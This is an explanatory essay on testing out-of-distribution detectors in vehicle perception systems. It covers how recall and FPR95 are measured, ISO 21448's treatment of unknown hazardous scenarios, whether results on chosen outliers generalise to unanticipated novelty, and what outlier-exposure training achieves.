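# What tests of out-of-distribution detectors can show about novelty nobody anticipated

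## How novelty detectors are tested, and what ISO 21448 asks about unknown scenarios

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how much each input differs from a model's training data and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Developers add these detectors to perception systems in cars, ships and robots because a neural network returns an answer for every input, and a wrong answer to an unfamiliar input may look like any other answer.

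Testing a detector requires someone to choose outliers. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers how manufacturers deal with scenarios that nobody has identified. Engineers and researchers disagree over whether results on chosen outliers can support a claim about unidentified ones. The disagreement is partly substantive, but it also arises because authors use some terms in different senses, especially "false positive" and "unknown".

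### A detector on a car

Imagine a car with a front camera and a classifier that sorts each object in view into one of five classes: car, truck, cyclist, pedestrian or traffic sign. Its developers trained it on labelled images of those classes, and a new image of the same kind is an in-distribution input. The car will also encounter other things on the road. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, lists debris, animals and unfamiliar vehicle types among them. If a mattress lies in the lane, the classifier can only label it as one of the five classes. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) points out that a network in this position often picks a known class with high confidence.

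A simple detector works from the classifier's own output. The classifier's last step, called the softmax, turns its raw outputs into five numbers, one per class, that add up to 1. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest of these numbers to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The detector's score can be 1 minus that largest number. An ordinary truck might get 0.98 for "truck" and score 0.02, while the mattress might get 0.41 for "truck" and score 0.59. With a threshold of 0.30, the detector passes the truck and flags the mattress.

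This score fails when the classifier is confidently wrong. If the classifier gives the mattress 0.97 for "truck", the score is 0.03 and the detector doesn't flag it. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, describe softmax outputs as commonly overconfident in this way. They prefer an energy score, which combines all the raw outputs. Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data, and some developers also train the detector on collected outliers (outlier exposure). The same questions about testing apply whichever score the developer picks.

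A flag only has an effect if another part of the vehicle acts on it. Hodge and colleagues mention human intervention and safe fallback mechanisms as possible responses, along with later updates to the data and the model. ISO (2022) defines the fallback as a response by the driver or the system that either continues the driving or brings the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition". For the mattress, that could mean slowing down and stopping on the hard shoulder, which works only if the flag comes early enough.

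False alarms can also cause harm. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) takes as its base case ISO's example of an automatic emergency braking system. The hazardous behaviour in that example is braking for something that is not there, because the car behind may run into the braking car. A detector that flagged everything would catch every unexpected object, such as a mattress, but it would make the car dangerous by triggering needless braking.

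Whether an input counts as unfamiliar depends on whether it is compared with the training data or with the driving system's operational design domain, the set of conditions for which its makers designed it. Hodge and colleagues give traffic signs as an example. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain of a car developed for Europe. The model may also never have learned a rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images, even though that sign lies inside the domain. Familiar objects can also look unfamiliar, as when a system trained on daytime pictures is used at night. A tester could put any of these cases into an outlier set, and the measured recall will depend on the mix.

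### Recall, false alarms and two meanings of FPR95

The usual test needs a set of normal images that the developers kept out of training and a surrogate outlier set, which is a collection of images that stands in for the novelty expected in use. Fishyscapes, a benchmark for driving, puts foreign objects into street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. Other outlier sets are less like the application. Becktor and colleagues wanted a classifier for an autonomous vessel in Aalborg, and they followed earlier papers in using six public datasets as outliers, including images of textures and photographs of house numbers.

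Recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags. The false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both. Invented figures for the car's detector show the pattern:

| Flag when the score exceeds | False alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2% | 80% |
| 0.45 | 5% | 90% |
| 0.30 | 12% | 95% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 97% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against false alarm rate over all thresholds. The area under it, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal input. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. Becktor and colleagues count it as an advantage that AUROC does not depend on the proportion of outliers in the test, but for a car this is also a reason for caution. If one image in 10,000 shows an outlier,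 a detector with a 5% false alarm rate and 90% recall raises about 500 false alarms for every 0.9 outliers it catches, and AUROC does not reflect this imbalance. AUROC also gives weight to thresholds that no manufacturer would use.

Throughout what follows, outliers are the positive class. Recall is then the true positive rate, and the false alarm rate is the false positive rate. Many papers do it the other way round, and the popular metric FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, changes its meaning with the choice:

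- With outliers as positives, FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of outliers. In the table this is 12%.
- With normal inputs as positives, FPR95 is the share of outliers that slip through when 95% of normal inputs pass. That is the 5% row, and the figure is 10%.

Becktor and colleagues found papers that cite one another but switch between counting normal inputs and counting outliers as positives without saying so. The practice persists. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) takes normal inputs as positives, but states this plainly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, makes the same choice and defines the metric as the proportion of outliers taken for normal, but then describes it as a measure of the model's propensity for false alarms. These are opposite failures, because a false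 alarm makes the car brake unnecessarily, while a missed outlier produces no reaction.

Hodge and colleagues sensibly recommend that a safety requirement for a detector give numbers, such as a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%. Unless the requirement also names the positive class, a supplier and a customer can sign it and understand it differently. AUROC doesn't depend on which class is positive, because swapping the classes and reversing the score leaves the area unchanged.

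### What 970 flags out of 1,000 establish

Suppose the tester collects 1,000 surrogate outliers for the car, mostly animals and objects lost from vehicles, and the detector flags 970. Measured recall is 97%. Another 1,000 images from the same source would give a slightly different count, so a careful tester reports a lower bound too. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the recall r that solves

P(at least 970 flags in 1,000 images, if true recall is r) = 0.05.

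The binomial distribution gives a lower bound of about 96% on true recall. If true recall were below that, a result this good would occur less than one time in twenty.

The bound holds only if the images are independent draws, which 1,000 frames from twenty video clips are not, and if future outliers come from the same source as the tested ones. Testing more images does not make the second condition more likely to hold. With 9,700 flags in 10,000 images, the bound rises to about 96.7%, but it still applies only to outliers from that source.

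The source can change even if no new kind of object appears on the road. For example, 900 of the 1,000 images might show objects the detector always catches, and the other 100 might show overturned trailers, of which it catches 70. The total is again 970. If trailers later make up half of the outliers the car meets, recall falls from 97% to 85%, even though the test set included every kind of object. The calculation gives no recall figure for kinds that were absent from the set.

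### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. It addresses cases where everything in a vehicle works as built and the vehicle still does something dangerous, for instance because its sensors and software cannot make sense of the scene. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in the vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) reports that UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires auditors to be competent in ISO 21448, and that German rules accept compliance with the standard as a sufficient sign of a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

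In the standard's account, harm begins with a weakness in the specification or in the system's technical performance. A "triggering condition", a specific condition of a driving scenario, activates the weakness, and the vehicle behaves hazardously. ISO's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake. Putze and colleagues give the example of plates of ice on the roof of a truck in front, which the automated car can barely observe, so it fails to keep a longer distance. They also found that the standard does not define "hazardous behaviour", on which most of the other terms depend, and they propose "behaviour of the functionality which can lead to a hazard".

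Scenarios fall into four areas, according to whether anyone has identified them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 2 | Area 1 |
| **Unknown** | Area 3 | Area 4 |

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) labeled the columns "safe" and "unsafe". The current edition, from 2022, replaced "unsafe" with "hazardous", but many papers still call Area 3 "unknown unsafe". Under the 2019 text, every hazardous scenario that somebody detects moves from Area 3 to Area 2, where engineers can work on it.

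The size of an area in the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is a poor guide to danger. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) stresses that size represents the number of scenarios, while risk also depends on how often each one occurs and how severe the harm is. One unidentified scenario that a fleet meets every week can therefore pose more risk than a thousand that it never meets.

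Clause 10 of the standard deals with known scenarios, so a manufacturer can test the car in each one and compare the results with a target. Clause 11 deals with unknown scenarios, which can't be listed and tested this way. Reichenbächer and colleagues quote its objective, which is to show that the "residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence". An acceptance criterion is a level of risk that counts as reasonable, such as one accident in so many kilometres.

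The requirement became stricter between editions. In the 2019 edition, the goal was to shrink Area 3 as far as an acceptable level of effort allowed, and manufacturers could rely on industry best practice, design measures, systematic analyses or dedicated experiments. In the 2022 edition, the goal is an acceptable probability, and according to Reichenbächer and colleagues, manufacturers must use statistics-based testing to prove they have met it. Betschinske and colleagues list exploration of real-world scenarios and long-term fleet testing among the recommended methods.

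Still, the clauses are less distinct than their titles suggest. The 2019 text's methods for Area 3 include long-term vehicle tests and fleet tests, but also methods that rely on cases somebody thought of beforehand: corner cases, simulation of selected scenarios, and test cases that engineers derive "by error guessing". A manufacturer who presents a detector's score on hand-picked outliers under Clause 11 is therefore following precedent in the standard, though this doesn't settle whether the score is adequate evidence.

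ISO 21448 is being revised. The German standards body DIN lists a project titled *Road vehicles* with a start date of 14 October 2025, and ISO's record for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* shows that a working-draft study began on 3 July 2026. The 2022 text remains in force until a second edition appears.

### Unknown to whom?

To call a scenario "unknown", we have to say who does not know about it. For a detector on a car, there are at least four possible answers, and the ice plates can serve as an example of each.

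| Unknown to | Meaning | Can a test set contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | No ice plates among the training images | Yes, easily |
| The developer | Nobody on the design team thought of ice plates | Yes, if the tester did |
| The tester | Nobody who built the test thought of them | Only by luck, for instance in unsorted recordings from the road |
| Everyone | Nobody anywhere had thought of them before the first plate fell | Not before it happens |

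Research on OOD detection and on its close relative, open-set recognition, mostly uses "unknown" to mean unknown to the model. The Dropout Sampling paper defines unknown unknown classes as classes unseen during training. *LORD* (2023) uses the same definition, and the experimenters put the unknown unknowns in the test set themselves. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives an unfamiliar sample at test time as its example of an unknown unknown. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) is a little stricter and also requires that no side information, such as a description of the class, be available in training. That requirement still concerns what went into training and leaves open whether the developers had thought of the class. *2COOOL* (2025), the programme of a workshop on driving hazards, includes the question of how a system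 can recognise an object never seen in training, but one of its examples is an animal on the highway, which any driver could have anticipated.

*A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses the term differently, reserving "unknown unknowns" for unseen instances from unexplored distributions on which the model's prediction is generally overconfident and false. By that definition, an ice plate that the classifier labels with low confidence would not qualify, even if it surprised the engineers.

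In ISO 21448, whether a scenario is unknown depends on what the people responsible for the vehicle's safety know at the time. The standard's definitions note that a weakness of the system can be known or unknown "at a given point in the system lifecycle", and a scenario leaves Area 3 when those people find it. A scenario can be unknown even if everything in it is familiar. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), which works from the 2019 text of the standard, distinguishes an unknown factor from an unknown combination of known factors. For example, a hazard analysis may cover heavy rain, low sun and a sudden cut-in separately but not all three together.

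From here on, "unanticipated novelty" means a kind of input that neither the developer nor the tester thought of before it occurred. A "known unknown" is a kind that somebody has named or collected but the model never learned to classify. Most of the "unknown unknowns" in benchmark papers are known unknowns by this definition, because the experimenters knew what they were and withheld them from the model. The shared phrase is therefore not enough reason to apply a benchmark result to Area 3.

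### Three claims

A manufacturer with a well-tested detector might want to assert any of the following.

- The *test-set claim*: the detector flags at least 96% of outliers from the source that supplied the test.
- The *novelty claim*: the detector flags at least some stated share of unanticipated novelty.
- The *risk claim*: the residual risk from Area 3 is below the target.

If the draws were independent, the 970 flags support the test-set claim. The novelty claim also requires transfer, here meaning that recall on the outliers in the test carries over to kinds of outlier not in the test.

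The risk claim requires still more evidence, because Area 3 and the set of unfamiliar images only partly overlap. A plastic bag may be unfamiliar to the model but harmless. In ISO's braking example, the object is a road sign, a familiar object that a detector of unfamiliar images may not flag. Scenarios also unfold over time, but the detector in the example scores one image at a time. Ordinary cars and cyclists in an unusual sequence can create a hazardous scenario even when every frame looks normal.

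A rough formula shows what is missing. Suppose that unidentified hazardous scenarios arrive at a rate of λ per hour, that the detector flags a share r of them, and that the fallback copes with a share s of those flagged. The rate at which they get through is

λ × (1 − r × s).

If λ is one scenario per 10,000 hours and s is 90%, one scenario gets through about every 79,000 hours when r is 97%, and about every 18,000 hours when r is 50%. The detector test gives a value for r only on the assumption that these scenarios resemble the surrogate outliers, and it gives no value for λ or s. An estimate of λ has to come from another source, such as long-term driving.

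## The view that the evidence is circular

Philip Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, argues that unusual road situations are too numerous for developers to catch them all in training. A robotaxi therefore has to recognise when it needs human help, which Koopman calls far from a solved problem. A detector with high recall on unanticipated novelty would do much to solve it. Sceptics doubt that testing a detector on outliers somebody chose can show that it has this property. They can fully accept a claim about its recall on the test set, because they object only to inferring from it that the detector will also catch novelty nobody anticipated.

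### Four premises

The objection runs as follows:

1. A test set contains only outliers that somebody thought of.
2. Once somebody puts a scenario into a test set, the scenario is known and no longer belongs to Area 3.
3. Recall on the test set therefore applies to Area 3 only if the chosen outliers represent the ones nobody chose.
4. No test on the chosen outliers can establish that they do.

Measured recall alone therefore can't support a claim about Area 3. This argument is a reconstruction. Safety engineers and machine-learning researchers state parts of it, often for other purposes, but they don't combine them in this way.

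*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) supports the premise that testers choose what they already have in mind. It describes the accepted protocol as using datasets considered out-of-distribution "by human prior knowledge". In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) add that the set of possible outliers is infinite, so testers use a proxy dataset, and that the usual choice of proxy is relatively arbitrary. The premise has an exception, since unsorted road recordings may contain things nobody thought of.

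The second premise is the rule in ISO 21448 that a scenario leaves Area 3 once somebody finds it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, and *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) restate this rule. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) and related posts treat edge cases similarly: by definition, an edge case stops being one once somebody identifies and handles it.

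This premise matters less to the argument than it seems to. Madala and Do also point out in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* that the standard goes by what engineers know. A mattress therefore leaves Area 3 when a tester photographs it for the test set, but it may still resemble things that remain there. So the argument depends mainly on whether the chosen outliers are representative.

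Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, argue that the original problem returns when a detector is given an outlier unlike those in the set used to build it. Mukhoti and colleagues see no guarantee that results on the usual dataset pairs will generalise to the real world. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) reports that detection methods perform inconsistently across such pairs. It suggests that researchers stop testing new methods on a few pairs and look for narrower problems on which a method performs consistently.

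Koopman, Kane and Black come closest to the fourth premise, although they write about testing whole vehicles. They argue that even a perfect simulation leaves open which events to simulate. They cite the "pesticide paradox", according to which a system debugged until it passes a test suite is free only of the bugs the suite can find.

A second outlier set doesn't remove the difficulty. Mukhoti and colleagues generated artificial outliers from the training data and found that models which did well on them also did well on conventional benchmarks. They suggest that a tester might not need a separate outlier dataset, on the stated assumption that standard benchmarks indicate real-world performance. Agreement between two sets that researchers chose can't confirm that assumption, though disagreement can count against it. For example, if a detector's recall is 97% on animals and 40% on lost cargo,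 the tester learns that high recall on animals doesn't carry over to lost cargo.

### How wide the gap is

Suppose that a share w of the novelty a car meets resembles the test set, in the strict sense that the detector's recall on it equals the measured recall r. Let q be the recall on everything else. Overall recall is then

w × r + (1 − w) × q.

The test gives no value for q, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Overall recall therefore lies between wr and wr + (1 − w). For the car's detector, with r at 97%:

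| Share of novelty that resembles the test set (w) | Lowest overall recall | Highest overall recall |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | 97% |
| 90% | 87% | 97% |
| 60% | 58% | 98% |
| 30% | 29% | 99% |

The gap between the two limits is always 1 − w. More test images make the estimate of r more precise but don't narrow the gap. If w is 60%, using the lower confidence bound on r in the formula gives a minimum recall of 57.6% after 1,000 images and 58.0% after 10,000. Guaranteeing 90% recall on novelty would require w to be at least 93%. Measuring w would require a sample of the novelty that occurs on the road, and the manufacturer doesn't have one.

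This range also affects the risk claim. In the earlier example, one unidentified hazardous scenario occurs every 10,000 hours, and the fallback copes with 90% of those flagged. If recall on these scenarios could be anywhere from 58% to 98%, one could go unhandled as often as every 21,000 hours or as rarely as every 86,000.

Some detectors do worse than chance on particular sources of outliers, which makes a recall near zero on the remaining novelty less far-fetched. A detector that flagged inputs at random would catch outliers at its false alarm rate, but one that does worse than chance can catch fewer. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark covering nearly 40 methods, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) attached simple detectors to a network that estimates people's ages from photographs of their faces. The detector that uses the largest softmax value had an AUROC of 58% on images of textures but 40%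 on photographs of places, while the energy score had 45% on textures and 64% on places. An AUROC below 50% means that the detector tended to score the outliers as more familiar than the faces. A tester who used only one of these sources would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

### Training, tuning and test outliers

A developer may have to choose three sets of outliers: one to train the detector, one to tune it and one to test it. If more than one set comes from the same source, the test result overstates how well the detector works.

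The clearest case of circularity is overlap between training and test data. Zhang and colleagues report that in the first version of OpenOOD, some categories of outlier appeared in both, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. Suppose the car's developers train the detector on 500 pictures of mattresses labelled "unfamiliar". If it then flags mattresses in the test, that shows it can recognise mattresses but gives no evidence that it can flag a kind of object it never saw in training.

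Separating the categories may not be enough. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) warns that a model can learn signatures of the datasets themselves, which inflates AUROC. For example, if all the car's lost-cargo pictures came from one web archive, the detector might learn to recognise the archive's image compression, which would be absent when the car met a real mattress on the road. To avoid such leaks, the paper divides its outlier datasets into a "near" group, which is harder to tell from normal data, and a "far" group, which is easier, and uses one group for training and the other for testing.

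Tuning means choosing the threshold and any other adjustable settings. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) found that most methods of the time assumed access to samples from the outlier dataset used in the test, and used those samples to set their parameters. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings on the same 1,000 outliers and reports the best result. Part of the best setting's advantage is luck, which a retest on fresh images from the same source would reveal. Another part may be a good fit to that source, such as a setting that happens to suit large, brightly coloured objects, which the retest would not reveal.

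Shafaei and colleagues proposed using three datasets as a remedy: normal images, one set of outliers for building the detector, and a different set for testing it. The change mattered because a plain classifier that was nearly perfect on two datasets averaged 68% accuracy on an unseen third, where guessing gives 50%. Zhang and colleagues now keep the categories for training, tuning and testing apart, but this separation is still incomplete by the stricter standard of the 2026 work. In the benchmarks built on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, the tuning outliers are 20 categories from the Tiny ImageNet dataset, and other Tiny ImageNet categories appear in the test, so a detector could benefit from whatever the pictures in that dataset have in common.

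Developers can also tune detectors without real outliers. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) lists some earlier substitutes, including images of random noise and normal images with tiny changes designed to mislead the network. It adds that nobody had treated the problem formally before. These substitutes avoid borrowing from the test set, but the developer still decides what unfamiliar inputs should look like.

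Strict separation removes the inflation but does not check the premise of representativeness. If one team writes all three lists, an object nobody on the team thought of will be missing from all three.

### Whether "circular" is the right word

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues call a safety argument circular if it reasserts its claim as a premise or defines a key term so that the claim becomes trivially true.

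The manufacturer's argument doesn't fit this definition. The manufacturer argues that the detector flagged 970 of 1,000 chosen outliers and that these outliers represent unanticipated novelty, so the detector will flag about 97% of unanticipated novelty. The conclusion isn't among the premises, and the test could have gone badly, with 400 flags instead of 970. The argument lacks support for the premise that the chosen outliers represent unanticipated novelty. Greenwell and colleagues list this problem separately as "unrepresentative sample", which they class as a mathematical fallacy.

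A manufacturer might reply that nobody has shown the sample to be unrepresentative. That would be an argument from ignorance, which treats a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. Such an argument is acceptable if it cites a sufficiently exhaustive search for counter-evidence, so the manufacturer could usefully look hard for outliers that the detector misses and report the search. More evidence of this kind would not help an argument that really was circular.

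Some related arguments are circular. A manufacturer might cite high recall as proof that the detector recognises novelty in general, and then cite this general ability to argue that the test set was representative. Someone could also define an unfamiliar input as one that the detector flags, which makes recall 100% by definition. OpenOOD v1.5 contains a milder case. For ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues found it hard to sort outlier datasets into near and far by meaning, so they sorted them by how well detectors performed. Detectors therefore do worse on the near group by construction. This is harmless if "near" only means "difficult", but the result could not be used in a safety case to show that outliers close in meaning to the training classes are harder to detect.

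The fault in most detector evidence is therefore better called unsupported extrapolation than circularity. The sceptics' conclusion still holds, because an argument with an unsupported step doesn't establish its conclusion either.

### What novelty lacks

Defenders of outlier testing can reply that all testing extrapolates, so rejecting evidence merely because it requires extrapolation would rule out nearly all evidence. Engineers crash a few cars and draw conclusions about thousands they never crash. Even the test-set claim extrapolates from 1,000 images to images nobody tested.

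But ordinary extrapolation has a basis. The test-set claim relies on independent draws from one source, so the binomial bound holds whatever that source contains, even if the tester can't describe it. Shafaei and colleagues note that in machine learning generally, measured error stops predicting later performance when the data in use come from a different distribution. Engineers don't pick crash-test cars to represent every possible vehicle, but cars of one model share a design, and mechanics explains why they should crumple alike. For unanticipated novelty, the tester has no population to draw from and no comparable theory linking a detector's response to mattresses with its response to things nobody has imagined.

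The formal definitions show what is missing. Zhang and colleagues call a distribution out-of-distribution if it puts its probability where the training distribution puts almost none. A great many distributions meet this condition, and nothing in the definition makes one more relevant than another. They then define a detector's "open space risk", which in the terms used here is

(1 − recall) / [(1 − recall) + (1 − false alarm rate)].

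With 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, the risk is about 0.10. If recall is 50% on another distribution of outliers, the same detector at the same threshold has a risk of about 0.34. The risk can't be calculated until somebody chooses the outliers. Shafaei and colleagues meet a similar problem when they consider adding a "None" class to a classifier. They ask whether it should cover every possible array of pixels or only natural images.

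For a car, the population that matters is, in principle, whatever the fleet will meet on the road. A tester who picks outliers at a desk doesn't sample from that population, and the omissions are unlikely to be random. Koopman, Kane and Black note that some situations, such as a light haze that makes perception fail, are exceptional for an automated system but wouldn't strike a human test designer as unusual. Koopman describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. A tester looking for strange objects would be unlikely to list a person in a raincoat. The cases missing from such a test set may therefore be ones on which the model does especially badly.

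Sampling from the road would avoid this selection, but it may take a very long time. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) imagines a vehicle that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing reveals each kind about ten times. If there are 100,000 kinds, the same testing reveals about 1% of them, and fixing all of those lengthens the interval between surprises to only 1.01 million miles. Koopman puts a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", the term for a pattern in which very many rare kinds together make up much of the total. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a blog post about the same problem, also describes it only as something that could defeat a cycle of driving, failing and fixing.

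Even in the case with 100,000 kinds, the roughly 1,000 surprises from such a drive would be better evidence than 1,000 outliers chosen by researchers, because nobody selected the surprises. If they arrived independently and conditions stayed the same, the detector's recall on them would be a fair estimate of its recall on later surprises, including kinds not yet seen. But independence is doubtful, as Koopman, Kane and Black point out, because unfamiliar-looking pedestrians turn up together at Halloween and a snowstorm affects every vehicle in the area at once.

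## The view that broad outlier sets measure a general ability

The sceptics' argument has one exception, a detector with a general sensitivity to the unfamiliar. Nobody can list unanticipated novelty, but a tester could still predict how such a detector would respond to it, because its responses to mattresses, ice plates and things nobody has imagined would have a common cause. Some machine-learning researchers think a detector can acquire this sensitivity from a broad collection of outliers. If so, high recall on several kinds of outlier that were absent from training is also evidence about recall on the next kind.

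If broad outlier sets measure a general ability, each kind of outlier counts as one trial, however many images it includes. Testing more kinds might therefore answer the sceptics, but adding images of the same kinds would not. Suppose the car's detector does well on all of 8 kinds that were absent from its training data. If those kinds were a random draw from the novelty the car will meet, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the share of that novelty it handles well would be about 69%. With 59 kinds out of 59, the bound would be 95%. Real test sets aren't drawn at random, so these figures only illustrate why the breadth of a test matters more here than the number of images.

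### How outlier exposure works

The idea that this ability can be taught goes back largely to Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. They took a finished classifier and trained it a little further on labelled normal images and unlabelled auxiliary outliers together. The training minimises

average of [−log f_y(x)] over normal images + λ × average of H(U; f(x′)) over auxiliary outliers.

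In the first term, f_y(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class y of a normal image x. This is the usual training objective, and it rewards confident, correct answers. The added term applies to each auxiliary outlier x′. It is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution U, which gives all k classes the same probability, and the classifier's output:

H(U; f) = −(1/k) × (log f_1 + log f_2 + … + log f_k).

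For the car's five classes, H can't fall below log 5, or about 1.61, and it reaches that value only when every class gets 0.20. Suppose a picture of a mattress is among the auxiliary outliers:

| Output for the mattress | H | Added to the total when λ = 0.5 | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 for "truck", 0.0075 for each other class | 3.92 | 1.96 | 0.03 |
| 0.24 for "truck", 0.19 for each other class | 1.61 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

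Training therefore pushes the classifier from the first output towards the second. At a threshold of 0.30, the detector misses the mattress before training and flags it afterwards.

The weight λ sets how much this matters compared with classifying normal images correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, after looking for values that barely affected accuracy. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the classifier's error rate rose only from 5.16% to 5.27%.

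The only outliers in the formula are those in the auxiliary set. A network can reduce the added term by learning what those outliers look like, which helps it detect only similar ones, or by learning a narrower idea of what counts as normal, which should help it detect any outlier. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped networks would learn the narrower idea, and tested whether they did.

### Results on outliers kept out of training

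The classifiers of house numbers and of the CIFAR classes used auxiliary outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web photographs. The classifiers for Tiny ImageNet and for Places365, a dataset of scenes such as rooms and landscapes, used outliers from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes. Each classifier was then tested on eight or nine other sets of outliers, ranging from random noise to photographs of places.

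Hendrycks and colleagues also kept the test outliers out of the tuning. They chose λ using uniform noise and distorted versions of normal images, such as pictures cut into 16 patches that were then shuffled. They counted outliers as positives, so the figures below are false alarm rates at 95% recall, averaged over the test sets.

| Normal images | Before exposure | After exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3% | 0.1% |
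| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The most striking example is the house-number classifier, whose auxiliary outliers were natural photographs. With them, its false alarm rate at 95% recall on icons and emojis fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. Learning to recognise photographs of landscapes or animals wouldn't obviously help with emojis, so the result suggests the classifier had learned something about house numbers instead. This is also an easy case, because house numbers look similar to one another and very different from emojis.

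Exposure did much less for outliers that resembled the normal images. When the scene classifier was tested on 69 scene categories that are not in Places365, the rate went from 87.3% to 87.5%, whereas the same exposure had cut it from 19.9% to zero on house numbers. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10 images, the rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%. An unfamiliar type of vehicle seen by a car is probably closer to these cases than to an emoji seen by a house-number camera.

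The metric also overstates how well the detector would work in practice, because it sets a separate threshold for each test set, at the point where recall reaches 95%. After exposure, the CIFAR-10 detector reached this recall with a false alarm rate of 0.7% on one kind of noise and 28.0% on CIFAR-100. A detector in a car has one threshold, which engineers must set before they know which outliers the car will meet. At the threshold set for that noise, recall on CIFAR-100 would be well below 95%.

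### What makes a useful training outlier

Hendrycks and colleagues found that some auxiliary sets barely helped the detector. When they used normal images with added noise as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new outliers. They also compared real photographs as outliers with images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images that another can't tell from real ones. The false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 was 32.3% with neither, 37.3% with GAN images and 11.8% with real photographs.

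The variety of outliers mattered more than their number. When a CIFAR-10 classifier was exposed to ten CIFAR-100 classes, the area under its precision-recall curve, a measure that takes the rarity of outliers into account, was 78.5%. It rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50, and further classes barely helped. Using only 50,000 of the web photographs made almost no difference. Both findings fit the idea of a general ability, since a detector that only memorised kinds of outlier should keep improving as it saw more of them. But the plateau could also mean that more classes from the same source eventually stop adding anything new.

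Researchers disagree about whether training outliers should lie close to the normal data. Mukhoti and colleagues recommend using generated images that resemble the normal data. Hendrycks and colleagues found that giving extra weight to difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest ones but made detection of noise slightly worse. If a single ability explained all the results, training on difficult outliers should not have worsened detection of easy ones such as noise.

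### Different images or different kinds?

Hendrycks and colleagues described their auxiliary data as entirely disjoint from the test data. This could mean that the two share no images or, more strictly, no kinds of object. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes the standard method as allowing partial overlap, which is looser than the original paper's rule.

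For the CIFAR classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues removed from the web collection only the individual images that also appear in the CIFAR datasets, so another photograph of an apple or a bedroom could stay. Their code repository later offered an alternative set of 300,000 images, from which they had removed images belonging to the classes of CIFAR, Places or LSUN, another scene dataset. These datasets supply three of the eight test sets for each CIFAR classifier (Places365, LSUN and the other CIFAR dataset). The need to remove such images implies that the larger collection contained images from those classes.

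On CIFAR-10, the average false alarm rate fell from 34.9% to 9.5% across all eight test sets, and from 30.0% to 3.8% when the three affected by this overlap are left out. Overlap with those three sets therefore can't explain the whole gain. However, three of the five remaining sets are computer-generated patterns. The other two are textures, where the rate fell from 42.8% to 12.2%, and house numbers, where it fell from 28.8% to 4.8%.

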